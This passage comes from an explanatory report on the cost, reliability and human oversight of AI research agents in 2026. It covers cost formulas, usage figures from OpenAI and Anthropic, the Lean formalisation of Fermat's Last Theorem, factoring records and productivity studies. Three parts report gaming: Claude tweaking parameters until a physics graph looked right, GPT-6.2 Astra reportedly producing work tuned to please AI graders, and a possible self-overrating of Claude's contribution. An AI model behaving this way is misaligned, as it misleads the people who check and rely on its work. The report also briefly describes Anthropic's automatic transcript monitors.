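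In some of the failures, one flaw was enough to spoil the result. An output limit that GPT-6 Astra set too low invalidated the main finding of its report for Epoch AI, and the C compiler's startup code was correct but too big to use. In other cases, the parts are more independent. A biologist can use gotree without its date-editing command, and a maintainer can take good data-preparation code from a project even if its paper is worthless.

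Mathematics is the best evidence that multiplication isn't the whole explanation. A proof fits the O-ring model almost perfectly, because one invalid step spoils it, yet agents have done some of their best work in mathematics. Lean finds the invalid step, and the agent repairs it. A long chain of parts is evidently manageable if something can identify the bad part reliably and with little effort. The output limit did so much damage because nothing in the run identified it.

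### What better models, longer specifications and larger budgets should do

These explanations can all be partly true, but they give different advice to someone who wants better results.

| If the main problem is... | Better models should... | Longer specifications should... | Larger budgets should... |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compounding error | help most on long tasks | help little | pay for more attempts, which help if a program can pick out the good one |
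| Unstated requirements | guess more of them | help a great deal | help little |
| Weak feedback | improve mainly at checkable work | help if they include checks the agent can run | help mainly where there is a score |
| Poor judgement about when to give up | help if their judgement also improves | help little | go unspent or go into the wrong approach |
| One weak part | seem to make little difference until that part improves | help if they address that part | help if the agent spends them on that part |

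Results on nearly every test have improved with better models, which is consistent with all five explanations. The results in *Into the Unknown* help a little more in choosing between them. GPT-6 Astra met more of the scientists' conditions than GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model wrote a paper that passed every check. Compounding error and the O-ring model both predict this pattern, because in both the whole improves much later than most of its parts.

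Longer specifications have had mixed results. Agents follow exact instructions for a piece of software very well, particularly if the instructions describe the checks, but the rule about exploring before writing made little difference in the shadow evaluations. It seems easier to specify a property of the result than good judgement.

The clearest evidence comes from how agents used their budgets. In the shadow evaluations, both agents finished with more than half of their model credit unspent. In mathematics and in Wen and colleagues' search for training methods, agents used large budgets to try hundreds of ideas, and a proof checker or a score identified the ones that worked. Weak feedback explains this contrast better than the other four causes do. It also helps to explain why compounding errors and single weak parts do much more damage in an open-ended paper than in a proof. No experiment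 has yet changed the feedback while keeping the task, model and budget the same, so other differences between these projects may account for some of the contrast.

### Is the gap a passing stage?

Gusev and Bernal Neira argue that people draw the wrong lesson from studies of what agents can't do, because each study describes one model at one time, and later models can build on any capability that an earlier one has shown. They say that since 2019, new models have overcome such limitations within months, but accept that the trend could stop. They recommend repeating failed experiments when new models come out and comparing the results with those from six months or a year earlier.

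Cotra predicted in mid-January 2026 how AI would progress over the year, and by early March she found her forecasts for software "much too conservative". A model released two and a half months after the previous one had raised the best measured horizon from about five hours to about 12. Karpathy's view also changed quickly after he described the march of nines in a 2025 interview. *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook* reports that he later identified December of that year as a turning point, before which coding agents were useful in stretches but often wrong. Even in the interview, he expected software to advance faster than self-driving cars, because software is far easier to change than anything physical.

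On METR's tasks, newer models reliably complete work that earlier ones completed only some of the time, but they are still unreliable on longer tasks. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a person two hours and 17 minutes. Nine months later, Claude Mythos Preview had an 80% chance of completing tasks that take a person about three hours. Those tasks were still at most a fifth as long as the ones it had a 50% chance of completing. Kwa and colleagues had found a ratio of about one to five between these two lengths in 2025.

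Evidence from inside OpenAI is less encouraging. Naam finds that the company's horizon on its own internal tasks, at an 80% success rate, grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than projected from METR's chart. This suggests that the gap is not closing at the same rate everywhere. However, the comparison depends on converting one measure into another, and employees may have given agents messier work as the models improved, which would slow the growth of the internal figure.

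Gusev and Bernal Neira also cite a theoretical analysis in which the human effort a project needs stays proportional to how much of the project is new, even as agents become more capable. If that is right, automating the familiar parts of a project saves people much of the work but leaves them the new part, and they then have time to start more projects with new parts. The recent results in mathematics are evidence against a strict version of this claim, because agents found some of the new ideas themselves.

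The two sides may be describing different things. Agents will probably finish many of the tasks that defeat them today. They already did so with Epoch AI's basic charts, which its staff then dropped from their tests. But people respond by giving agents harder tasks, which come back unfinished. The British computer scientist Douglas Hartree noticed something similar about early computing projects, saying that the time left until completion "tends to become constant".

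## What does a finished result cost in money and human attention?

Model usage is the easiest cost to look up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, notes that Claude Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, considerably less than Fable 5.1. Customers can pay double to get their output 2.5 times as fast. A $50 run that spends five hours generating output would then cost $100 and finish three hours sooner. The extra $50 is worth paying if somebody would otherwise sit waiting, but not if the run goes overnight.

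Anthropic recommends Fable 5.2 only for the hardest technical projects. It suggests starting most tasks on Claude Opus 5.5 and moving down to Sonnet 5.5 for well-defined everyday work, or to Haiku 5.5 for simple bulk jobs, such as sorting messages into categories.

The runs described so far cost anything from a few dollars to tens of thousands:

| What the agents produced | Model usage | State of the result |
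|---|---|---|
| A paper by the AI Scientist (2024) | $6 to $15 | Relatively low quality, according to outside testers |
| A paper in ResearchArena | about $9 | None of the 117 papers met the standard of a top conference |
| A copy of the biology toolkit gotree | $251 | Failed one test of 2,001 |
| A paper in the shadow evaluations, by Claude Opus 4.8 | under $1,500 | Rejected by the experts |
| A paper on the detector question, by GPT-5.6 Sol | $3,000 | No new contribution |
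| Four weeks of work in optimisation theory and physical science | over $15,000 at per-token prices, or $800 by subscription | Many drafts, mostly unchecked |
| A C compiler | just under $20,000 | Works on many programs but can't replace GCC |

A more expensive run didn't necessarily come closer to a finished result. The nearly perfect copy of gotree cost $251. Epoch AI estimated that the same work would take an engineer two to 17 weeks, which would cost $8,000 to $68,000 at $100 an hour. The two papers on the detector cost several times as much as the gotree copy but didn't persuade anyone.

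None of these prices includes people's time. The AI Scientist's $6 manuscripts, for example, each took 3.5 hours of human work. Even at $20 an hour, that work costs $70, almost 12 times the bill for the model.

### From a run to an accepted result

Suppose someone runs an agent, checks the result, and runs the agent again if the result isn't worth keeping. Let c be the cost of a run, h the hours needed to check its result, w the checker's hourly wage, p the chance that the result is worth keeping, and r the hours needed to repair a result that is kept.

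The formula given earlier for mathematical proofs divides the cost of an attempt and its check by the success rate. A research draft usually needs repair as well, which adds wr. If the attempts are independent, the expected cost of an accepted result is therefore

C = (c + wh)/p + wr

As an illustration, take a run that costs $50, a wage of $100 an hour, two hours of checking, a 25% chance of success and three hours of repair. Each checked run costs $250, it takes four of them to get a good one, and the repair costs $300, so C is $1,300. These numbers are invented, but they show which changes matter:

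| Change | Cost of an accepted result | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| None | $1,300 | |
| Halve the price of a run | $1,200 | $100 |
| Halve the repair time | $1,150 | $150 |
| Halve the checking time | $900 | $400 |
| Double the chance of success | $800 | $500 |

An accepted result takes 11 hours of a person's time, which costs $1,100 before the cost of the runs. Eight of those hours go into checking, including six spent on runs that the person then discards. Someone who could do the whole job alone in less than 13 hours would do it more cheaply without the agent.

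Halving the checking time saves more than halving the price of the model only if the cost of checking a run, wh, is larger than the cost of the run itself, c. GPT-5.6 Sol's run cost $3,000. At that cost, halving the price would save $6,000 per accepted result, and halving the checking time would still save $400.

The formula overstates the value of retrying, because an agent that fails a task once is more likely to fail it again. Suppose the agent can't do half of the tasks and succeeds on 50% of its attempts at the rest. Its success rate on first attempts is still 25%, but its chance of success falls to 17% after one failure and 10% after two. If a person could do the job alone for $2,000, a success that needs $300 of repair saves $1,700. A third attempt would then save $170 on average but cost $250, so the person should stop after two failed attempts.

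### When bad runs go unnoticed

The formula also holds only if checking catches every bad run. Even with access to the code and logs, Fei and colleagues' AI judge missed 19% of the failures that experts had found. Suppose a checker accepts every good run and 20% of the bad ones. In the example, 40% of runs now pass instead of 25%, and the apparent cost of an accepted result falls from $1,300 to $925. An organisation that tracked only this figure would think its process had improved, although 37.5% of the accepted results were bad.

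For each sound result, the organisation also accepts 0.6 bad ones on average and spends time repairing them. If each does damage worth L dollars, the cost of a sound result is

$1,480 + 0.6 × L

At $5,000 of damage each, that comes to $4,480. The damage can be large because people build on results they trust. The sign error behind OpenAI's three withdrawn mathematics manuscripts undermined one argument and the work that depended on it. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the company also revised 14 other manuscripts on the day of the withdrawal and made further fixes later that month.

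Halving the checking time saves $400 if the faster check catches just as many bad runs. If it lets through 10% of the bad runs, the saving disappears once each one missed causes more than about $1,000 of damage.

Some models' failures are also harder to notice. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but often misjudges what the user wants, and that it is very good at producing work that an AI grader will rate highly. This is one commentator's impression, though Epoch AI's staff also rated the model's work well below Claude Fable 5.2's. If he is right, someone who relies on an AI grader will overestimate p for this model and won't find out until later.

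### OpenAI's researchers and their agents

OpenAI has published two accounts of how its research staff use agents. The first, *Research acceleration* (2026), came out in September. By mid-August the median member of the research organisation was using more than $600 worth of model output a day, at the prices customers pay, and the top tenth were using more than $7,000. According to the chart Willison describes, the median had been close to zero in February and about $150 in June, and most of the rise came after late July.

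OpenAI also counted agent-workdays, each equal to eight hours of agent running time regardless of output. Until June, its agents ran for fewer hours in total than its researchers worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday.

OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report followed in November. The table combines the September figures with the ones that The Rundown AI gives from the November report:

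| | Earlier | October |
|---|---|---|
| Median usage per researcher per day | over $600 (mid-August) | $2,400 |
| Agent-workdays per human workday | 3.1 (mid-August) | 5.7 |
| Success without help on tasks of two to four hours | 23% (March) | 46% |
| Success without help on tasks of four to eight hours | 13% (March) | 35% |

Coding-agent usage quadrupled in about two months, which agrees with Emberson's estimate in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. Usage by the heaviest users now costs as much as $23,000 a day, according to Udinmwen (2026) in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*.

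These are list prices. OpenAI doesn't pay them because it runs its own models, but an outside company would. For that company, $2,400 a day is $300 for each hour of an eight-hour day. That is three times the wage in the example, so at that level of use the model is no longer a minor part of the cost.

The rise in success rates from 13% in March to 35% in October would have made many more tasks worth delegating. Suppose a task would take a person six hours at $100 an hour, a run costs $50, and a successful run needs half an hour of repair. A success then saves $550 before the cost of the run. At March's rate, an attempt saves an average of about $72, or $22 after paying for the run, which covers only 13 minutes of checking. At October's rate, the savings cover 86 minutes.

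But OpenAI's researchers also changed which tasks they gave to agents, so the improvement may partly come from better choices about what to delegate. Udinmwen reports that agents succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs and failed 75% of complex tasks involving inference code, the software that runs a trained model. If a team delegated only these two kinds of work and training-run checks grew from 10% to 40% of its requests, its overall success rate would rise from 30% to 47% without the agents improving at either. The mix at OpenAI did shift in roughly this direction. In January researchers used agents mostly to write research and infrastructure code, and by August they were using them noticeably more to monitor runs and give technical help.

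Another reason for caution is that an AI classifier judged whether each task in the September report had succeeded, and OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Success is usually clearer for a program repair than for a judgement about which research direction looks promising, so the rates probably describe the more verifiable part of the work.

In the six months before the September report, people intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. Counting only unassisted successes therefore leaves out most successes of that length, though agents might have completed some of those tasks without help.

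The researchers value the agents highly. In a survey of 101 people for the November report, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount in exchange for three months of access to the best agents, though the choice was hypothetical. In interviews, researchers complained about agents' research judgement and about "AI slop", meaning careless or low-quality output. They credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but said Codex had helped produce key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra.

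More than two thirds of the researchers had at least four agents running at once at their daily peak, and they probably could not check all the output closely. Someone who spent eight hours only reviewing 5.7 agent-workdays of output would have 84 minutes for each workday. OpenAI doesn't regard running time as a measure of progress, and much of that time may go into work that nobody uses.

Researchers outside the AI companies also spend a lot of time checking output. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed more than half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists who use ChatGPT. The scientists asked for clarification, checking or revision after about a third of their requests, and did so more often when the request required more expertise. The people whose time is most expensive therefore do most of the checking. Nearly half of the scientists who answered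 a survey said they struggled to check the output, according to 智东西's *科学家拿AI干什么？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the same study.

### How much of Anthropic's work Claude leads

Anthropic measures how much of its research and development work people do and how much its model, Claude, does. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that AI companies publish this figure and two others, on how well they oversee their agents and how they divide their computing power.

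The measure uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from no AI involvement, through assisting, collaborating and leading, to working entirely alone. Claude leads a task if it does most of the work from a broad prompt while a person supervises. In Anthropic's example, Claude finds the fault in a broken data pipeline, repairs it, tests the repair and then asks an engineer whether to put it into use.

Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. A Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), adds that Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work and did none of it entirely alone.

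Anthropic built the measure from about 15,000 tasks sampled from its internal records for July, which it sorted into 378 detailed categories and weighted by the time people spend on them. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated the level of automation. If Claude tends to overrate its own contribution, the figure would be too high. The 26% can't be compared directly with OpenAI's 46% or 35%, because a task that Claude leads may still fail, and a task on which an OpenAI agent succeeds may be a small part of somebody's job.

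There is little outside evidence on what this work achieves. METR had access to Anthropic's internal information for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It measured improvement on clearly defined benchmark tasks at 1.9 times Anthropic's historical rate and judged that AI assistance probably explains most of the increase. But METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

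According to Anthropic's oversight figures, people can read very little of what the agents do. Each week, automatic monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts, and about 50 of the most serious reach a human reviewer. The system screens for dangerous behaviour, not for research flaws such as unfair comparisons or overly broad conclusions. It works because software can select which 50 transcripts a person should see, but no program can yet choose as reliably among research papers.

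### Ten steers per paper

In *pAI/MSc*, a project at MIT, Abdelmoneum, Beneventano and Poggio (2026) aim mainly to reduce the human attention that research takes. They estimate that turning a strong idea into a solid paper on machine learning theory often takes about 1,000 prompts, if agents can do it at all. Their goal is a system that needs at most ten "steers", or explicit interventions from the researcher. They would also like to cut the researcher's instructions from about a million tokens to about a thousand, enough for ten messages of 75 words each.

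The researcher supplies the hypothesis, and 23 specialised agents then review the literature, prove theorems, run experiments and write the paper. After each stage, the scaffold checks that the agents have produced the required files, such as a research plan and an assessment of the results, and sends incomplete work back.

Abdelmoneum and colleagues draw several lessons from building the system:

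- Plans improved when agents with different aims argued about them. One pushes for a question that practitioners care about, another for rigorous mathematics, and a third for a good story. A single agent settled too quickly on a generic plan.
- Theory and experiments came out better when the two groups of agents exchanged information only at set points. When they shared everything from the start, each group adopted the other's blind spots.
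- Earlier versions kept working after the paper was good enough, which wasted money and sometimes made it worse. The system now stops and asks for a steer when it expects another round to add little.

Ten steers is the project's goal, and Abdelmoneum and colleagues don't claim that the system reliably achieves it. They also say that the automatic checks can't certify that a result is correct or new, and that the researcher remains responsible for both. Limiting steers therefore saves attention during the run but doesn't necessarily shorten the final check, because somebody still has to read the proofs. If a prompt takes two minutes and a steer takes 20, the researcher's time during the run falls from 33 hours to just over three.

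Limiting the number of steers could also encourage people to delay necessary corrections. In the shadow evaluations, a steer on the first day might have saved several days of work on a weak idea. The total hours a person spends, including checking and repair, are a better measure than the number of times they interrupt.

### Which interventions help most?

A person can give the agent a fuller specification, write tests before the run, look at the work early, or review it at the end. No study has compared all four on the same tasks, so any comparison has to combine separate pieces of evidence with some arithmetic. The next table returns to the $1,300 example and shows how much time each of the first three could take before it stopped saving money, assuming a plausible effect for each.

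| Intervention | Assumed effect | Saving per accepted result | Time it can take |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuller specification | Success rate rises from 25% to 40% | $375 | 3¾ hours, once |
| Tests written first | Tests reject two thirds of bad runs before a person reads them | $400 | 4 hours, once |
| Early checkpoint | Success rate rises from 25% to 40% | $375 | 1½ hours in every run |

The formula already includes final review, as h. This review prevents bad results from getting through, but it happens after the agent has spent its budget, when the reviewer can only reject the work or repair it.

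Writing tests is probably the best use of effort when a program can check most of what the person wants. The agent can use the tests throughout the run, and people can reuse them. A set of tests that serves ten similar tasks can take ten times as long to write and still be worth writing. Carlini put most of his effort on the C compiler into its tests. But tests don't cover everything, and maintainers rejected about half of the patches that passed their tests.

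A fuller specification helps most when the missing information is specific and the person already knows it. In the earlier example of a job with ten unwritten requirements, writing down five raised the chance of success from 11% to 33%. At $250 per checked run, that saves about $1,570 per accepted result, enough to pay for more than 15 hours of writing. A fuller specification should help even more with a model that is poor at guessing what people want, and Mowshowitz finds that GPT-6.2 Astra is such a model. Instructions about how to think are less effective, as the exploration rule in the shadow evaluations showed.

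For open-ended research, an early checkpoint probably helps most. Both agents in the shadow evaluations had stopped exploring well before the end of the first day. An expert who read a one-page summary that evening could have asked for a fairer test of the abandoned ideas while the agents still had several days and most of their budget left. The experts who reviewed the finished papers found the same weaknesses, but too late to fix them. OpenAI's figures are consistent with this, since people stepped in during most of the successful longer tasks, but the figures don't show when those people stepped in or what they said.

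The person reviewing an agent's work at a checkpoint needs something quick to read. In half an hour, an expert would learn more from a list of hypotheses, with the test used for each one and the reason for dropping it, than from a polished draft. Safdar and Saadeldin's agent kept a log like this. The reviewer also has to know the subject, because otherwise the checkpoint may only make the agent more confident in a bad plan.

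### Does a bigger budget replace human attention?

A bigger budget can pay for more runs, or for more work within each run. More runs save human time only if software can choose among them. If it could pick out the good run in the example, a person would check one run instead of four, which would cut the human time from 11 hours to five and the cost of the accepted result from $1,300 to $700.

Without such a program, a person has to check the draft from every extra run. Spending more on each run still makes sense if it raises the chance of success. In the example, raising that chance from 25% to 50% would be worth paying up to $300 per run instead of $50. A model at half the price saves money only if its success rate stays above 22.5%, so the better model is generally the right choice when a person has to check everything by hand.

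Whether extra money raises the success rate depends on what limits the agent. More money would probably have done little for the agents in the shadow evaluations that left most of their credit unspent. OpenAI's researchers used far more agent time in October than in March, and their agents succeeded more often, but the models and tasks also changed, so those figures don't show how much the extra spending helped.

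Spending the money on AI reviewers is a possible compromise. A reviewer that opens the files and reruns the analysis can remove many bad drafts before a person sees them, and it costs far less than an expert. But suppose it passes every good run and 20% of the bad ones, like the checker described earlier. Out of 40 runs, it would accept an average of 10 good ones and six bad ones, and an expert would still have to identify the bad ones.

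## What can one person now accomplish?

One person with a team of agents can now direct work that used to occupy a whole research community, at least when a computer can check the result. The best-documented case is a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Anthropic published in September 2026.

### Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy a^n + b^n = c^n when n is a whole number greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. In 2024 Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London started a community project to translate a proof into Lean. Mathematicians expected the work to take years. Tianyi Peng, an Anthropic researcher whose group at Columbia University builds tools for such translations, wanted to see whether Claude could make any progress, and dozens of agents finished the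 translation in 11 days.

Peng's mathematical input consisted of occasional remarks about priorities, such as asking the agents to finish a particular theorem soon. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, people wrote no mathematics and only one line of Lean, the statement of the theorem. Still, "one researcher" understates the human contribution. According to the same document, a small team started the run. The agents also adapted 106 files from two earlier projects, one of them Buzzard's. DAPLab (2026), a laboratory at Columbia, names Peng and three other people as the builders of Prove2Me, the platform the agents worked on.

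The agents seem to have succeeded because of the Prove2Me platform. In the first attempts, which didn't use it, they soon lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. Prove2Me maps which theorem statements depend on which, so an agent can pick its next job without remembering the whole project. It also stores a plain-language description of each statement, which helps agents find and reuse one another's results.

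Lean rejects an invalid proof, but an agent can still waste days trying to prove something false. Other agents therefore usually checked a statement before anyone worked on it, and they caught several false ones early. On the third day, one agent pointed out that another's planned proof relied on a mistaken claim, and the second agent dropped the plan. On the fourth day, an agent noticed that a step estimated to take a few days depended on a theorem estimated to take months. The agents estimated their own speed poorly throughout. On the fifth morning, they estimated in their shared plan that the rest of a major part of the proof would take one to three weeks, and they finished it at about 9:40 that evening.

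The agents wrote about six billion output tokens. At Claude Fable 5.2's list price of $40 per million, that output would cost $240,000, not counting input tokens. The agents used an internal model roughly comparable to Fable 5.1, which was more expensive than 5.2. Anthropic doesn't say how many hours Peng spent.

Few individuals could pay for that, but smaller projects are affordable. In a separate experiment, Anthropic's researchers used three personal subscriptions over three days to formalise Vinogradov's theorem, which says that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes. At the $200 a month that Gusev and Bernal Neira paid per subscription, three cost $600 a month.

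The Fermat proof shows that the theorem follows from the axioms, but it is still a first draft for the maintainers of Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. It has 13 million lines, more than five times as many as Mathlib, and isn't yet in a form they would accept.

A later result shows how quickly one person can now build on such work. In late October, several groups posted Lean proofs refuting the exponential time hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how slowly computers must solve certain puzzles. Less than 24 hours later, Rousseau (2026) used their method in *Deterministic Factoring in Time N^o(1)* to show that a computer can factor a number N in fewer steps than any fixed power of N, once N is large enough. The best earlier guarantee was about the fifth root of N. His proof is about 35,000 lines long, far more than anyone could write by hand in a day, so agents presumably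 wrote most of it. To confirm the result, a reader has to understand only the 13-line statement. Rousseau used the method correctly before mathematicians understood it, since nobody had yet written a human-readable explanation. That would have been very risky without Lean.

### Two factoring records

Rousseau's theorem is about what is possible in principle. Factoring a number of several hundred digits still takes a great deal of computing, and RSA encryption relies on that difficulty. In 1991 the company RSA published a list of large numbers, each the product of two secret primes, and challenged people to factor them. The record was 829 bits from 2020 until September 2026, when two people beat it within 16 days of each other. Eric Lu, an engineer at Cognition, factored an 862-bit number, and Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored one of 896 bits.

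*RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that Lu worked with Cognition's agent Devin and Weis with Claude. The agents adapted existing open-source software to run on GPUs, and the two men used otherwise idle machines. The team that set the 2020 record needed several months and thousands of computers.

Early reports of Lu's method were confused. Lu said, perhaps as a joke, that he had used pencil and paper. Hall, in *What's the tech behind this new record-setting crypto crack?*, concluded that Lu had apparently used no AI and had presumably tried primes at random. But there are more than 10^127 primes with 130 digits, so nobody could find the right one that way. kjfriedo later credited GPUs and AI agents in *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*. Anyone can check Lu's result without knowing his method by dividing the published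 number by his factor.

Both men had relevant experience. Lu had found a factor of another very large number in 2019, and Weis wrote his doctoral thesis on cryptography. Their agents did the engineering, which agents do well, and didn't have to invent a new way of factoring. Emmanuel Thomé, who belonged to the 2020 team, told Hall that he expected Lu's number to take about three times as much computation as his team's, which he called "certainly feasible".

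It is hard to say how much labour the agents saved, because *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) gives the number and its two factors but not Weis's hours or the amount of computing. He also used idle GPUs, which cost him far less than renting GPUs would cost someone else.

### A physics paper in two weeks

A physics calculation has no such quick test, and the third case took much more human time. Matthew Schwartz, a theoretical physicist at Harvard, used Claude Opus 4.5 to write a paper about the shapes that particles form as they fly out of a collision. He chose a well-defined problem of the kind he might give a graduate student, and made it a rule never to edit a file himself. In *Vibe physics* (2026), he describes finishing the project in two weeks, when it would normally have taken about a year. It took more than 110 drafts, about 36 million tokens and 50 to 60 hours of his own time.

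Much of that time went into catching errors. Claude sometimes adjusted parameters until a graph looked right instead of finding out why it was wrong, and at one stage a central formula was incorrect. The drafts still looked professional, but Schwartz found the errors because he had spent years on similar calculations. He concluded that judging the work required expertise in the field.

He estimates that Claude made him about ten times as fast. If so, the work he did in about 55 hours would otherwise have taken about 550, or three and a half months full-time. This is one person's estimate, and he had picked the project because it seemed suitable.

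All of these cases are successes, and people have little reason to publicize failed attempts. The recorded failures come mostly from researchers who set out to count them. Trehan and Chopra, for example, made four attempts at a paper, and three failed.

### Working outside one's own field

People without the relevant training also use agents for technical work, but there is much less evidence on how well this works. Mowshowitz describes trials by Ethan Mollick, a professor of management, who asked Claude Fable 5.2 to hack some hardware, start a profitable business and carry out original academic research. Mollick called the model "almost" a general intelligence, though an uneven one. He could tell whether a device did what he wanted without being an engineer, but judging whether the research was new and useful required an academic.

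OpenAI found that more than a quarter of the work its business staff did with Codex was engineering or coding. Outside the company, the number of individual Codex users who aren't developers rose 137-fold between August 2025 and June 2026. These figures show that people are attempting unfamiliar work, but they don't measure how much of it an engineer would accept.

In Anthropic's study of its own staff, one engineer described working "very capably" on parts of software they would once have been scared to touch. Such a person is somewhere between an expert and a beginner, because they may not know the particular database but can recognize a bad program and know how to test one.

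### The limit on speed

Suppose a project takes a person 100 hours, and agents take on 90 of those hours. Even if the agents finish instantly and for free, the person still has to work ten hours per project, so they can complete at most ten times as many projects as before. If the person also spends 20 hours checking the agents' work, each project takes 30 hours and the maximum falls to about 3.3 times as many.

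In general,

greatest possible gain = 1 / (s + c)

where s is the share of the original work that the person still does and c is the time spent checking, as a share of the original time. Computer scientists call a version of this rule Amdahl's law, and use it to work out how much faster a program can run when only part of it speeds up.

| Work the person still does | Checking | Greatest possible gain |
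|---|---|---|
| 10% | none | 10 times |
| 10% | 20% | 3.3 times |
| 5% | 20% | 4 times |
| 1% | 20% | 4.8 times |
| 10% | 10% | 5 times |
| 10% | 20% per draft, and half the drafts are usable | 2 times |
| 10% | 20% per draft, and a quarter of the drafts are usable | 1.1 times |

Once a person spends longer checking an agent's draft than finishing it, better agents help mainly by making drafts quicker to check or by producing fewer bad ones. If an agent takes over nearly all the person's remaining work, leaving 1% of the task, the gain rises from 3.3 to 4.8. Halving the checking time instead raises it slightly more.

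Kwa, who works at METR, applies the same reasoning to programming. If everything other than coding is a strict bottleneck, faster coding can raise output only up to a fixed limit. If that other work used to take half of a programmer's time, output can at most double.

The rule also helps explain why the cases differ so much. In the Fermat project, the agents wrote the mathematics and Lean checked it, so s and c were both tiny and Peng's gain was enormous. Schwartz had to read the drafts himself. For a tenfold gain, his instructions and checks together could take only a tenth of the time he would have needed to work alone. A physicist working on a less familiar problem would probably need longer.

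### Running several projects at once

Agents also take time. In the example with 30 hours of human work, suppose the agents run for another 60 hours while the person waits. The project then takes 90 hours, barely less than the original 100. If the person runs three such projects at once, working on one while the agents work on the others, they finish all three in about 90 hours, and the gain is again 3.3 times.

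A fourth project wouldn't help, because the person is already busy all the time. Running projects in parallel lets someone reach the limit in the formula but doesn't raise it. It may lower the limit, since a person who returns to a project after two days has to remember what it was about. If switching between projects adds ten hours to each one, the gain falls to 2.5 times.

Heavy users' agents probably produce far more than the users can read. By June 2026, the top 1% of Codex users at OpenAI regularly ran more than 60 hours of agent work in a day. A person working eight hours would have less than eight minutes to check each hour of that work.

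At Anthropic, the ratio is lower but applies to the whole company. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August, agents in interactive use ran for six hours for every hour that employees worked. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. Wilmers and colleagues call human attention the bottleneck. Employees have responded with "meta-work", the study's term for building tools that show what the agents are doing and monitoring the flow of jobs. In the formula, meta-work lowers c, but the reduction is real only if the tools catch the errors that a careful reader would have caught.

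Parallel runs also change which projects are worth starting. Someone who can pursue one idea a year will usually choose a safe one. With five running at once, they can accept four failures, provided they can recognise the failures with little effort.

### What happened when someone measured

Accounts of single projects depend on people's guesses about how long the work would have taken without AI. In 2025, METR tested such guesses in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. Sixteen developers worked on 246 tasks in projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. They took 19% longer when AI was allowed. They had expected it to save 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20%.

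The tools in that trial are long out of date. In February 2026, METR reported results from a repeat of the experiment with newer ones. Developers from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI (confidence interval 38% less to 9% more), and newly recruited developers took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Both results are compatible with no effect. However, many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and others withheld the tasks they most wanted AI for, so the experiment probably missed much of the benefit.

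The first trial's most lasting lesson is that self-reports can be unreliable, since the developers were wrong even about whether AI had sped them up or slowed them down. In May 2026, METR cited research of this kind when it criticised an Anthropic risk report that relied partly on a staff survey. Schwartz's tenfold estimate calls for some of the same caution, though an error as large as the developers' is less likely when a project takes two weeks instead of several months.

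Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes METR's autumn 2026 assessment of Anthropic, which measured a whole company's progress. The equivalent of two and a half METR staff spent 11 weeks at the company, interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data. The main measure was Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark scores into one number. Since October 2025, the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

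The estimate depends on how METR analysed the benchmarks. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that other reasonable choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowered the figure to 1.4. METR suggests the figure may have fallen because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make the later rise look steeper, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

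METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models didn't cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, but thinks other factors probably contributed to the first part of it in late 2025. Anthropic's redactions prevent outsiders from checking this reasoning. METR took no payment from Anthropic beyond free model usage. It disclosed that one team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict reviewed that person's work.

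### Does doubled progress mean doubled researchers?

Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a company whose progress doubles may be speeding up its researchers by much more than that. Models improve partly because researchers find better methods and partly because companies train them with more computing power. If computing power grows no faster than before, methods have to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double. Cotra widens the range to two to three times because AI may not explain the whole speed-up.

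Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally, progress on methods rises with the square root of labour, so doubling progress takes four times as much labour and tripling it takes nine times as much. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Cotra's very uncertain estimate is about ten times as much labour, which she compares to giving every researcher ten days for each day that passes in the outside world. In informal reports, Anthropic's staff put the gain at about 12 times.

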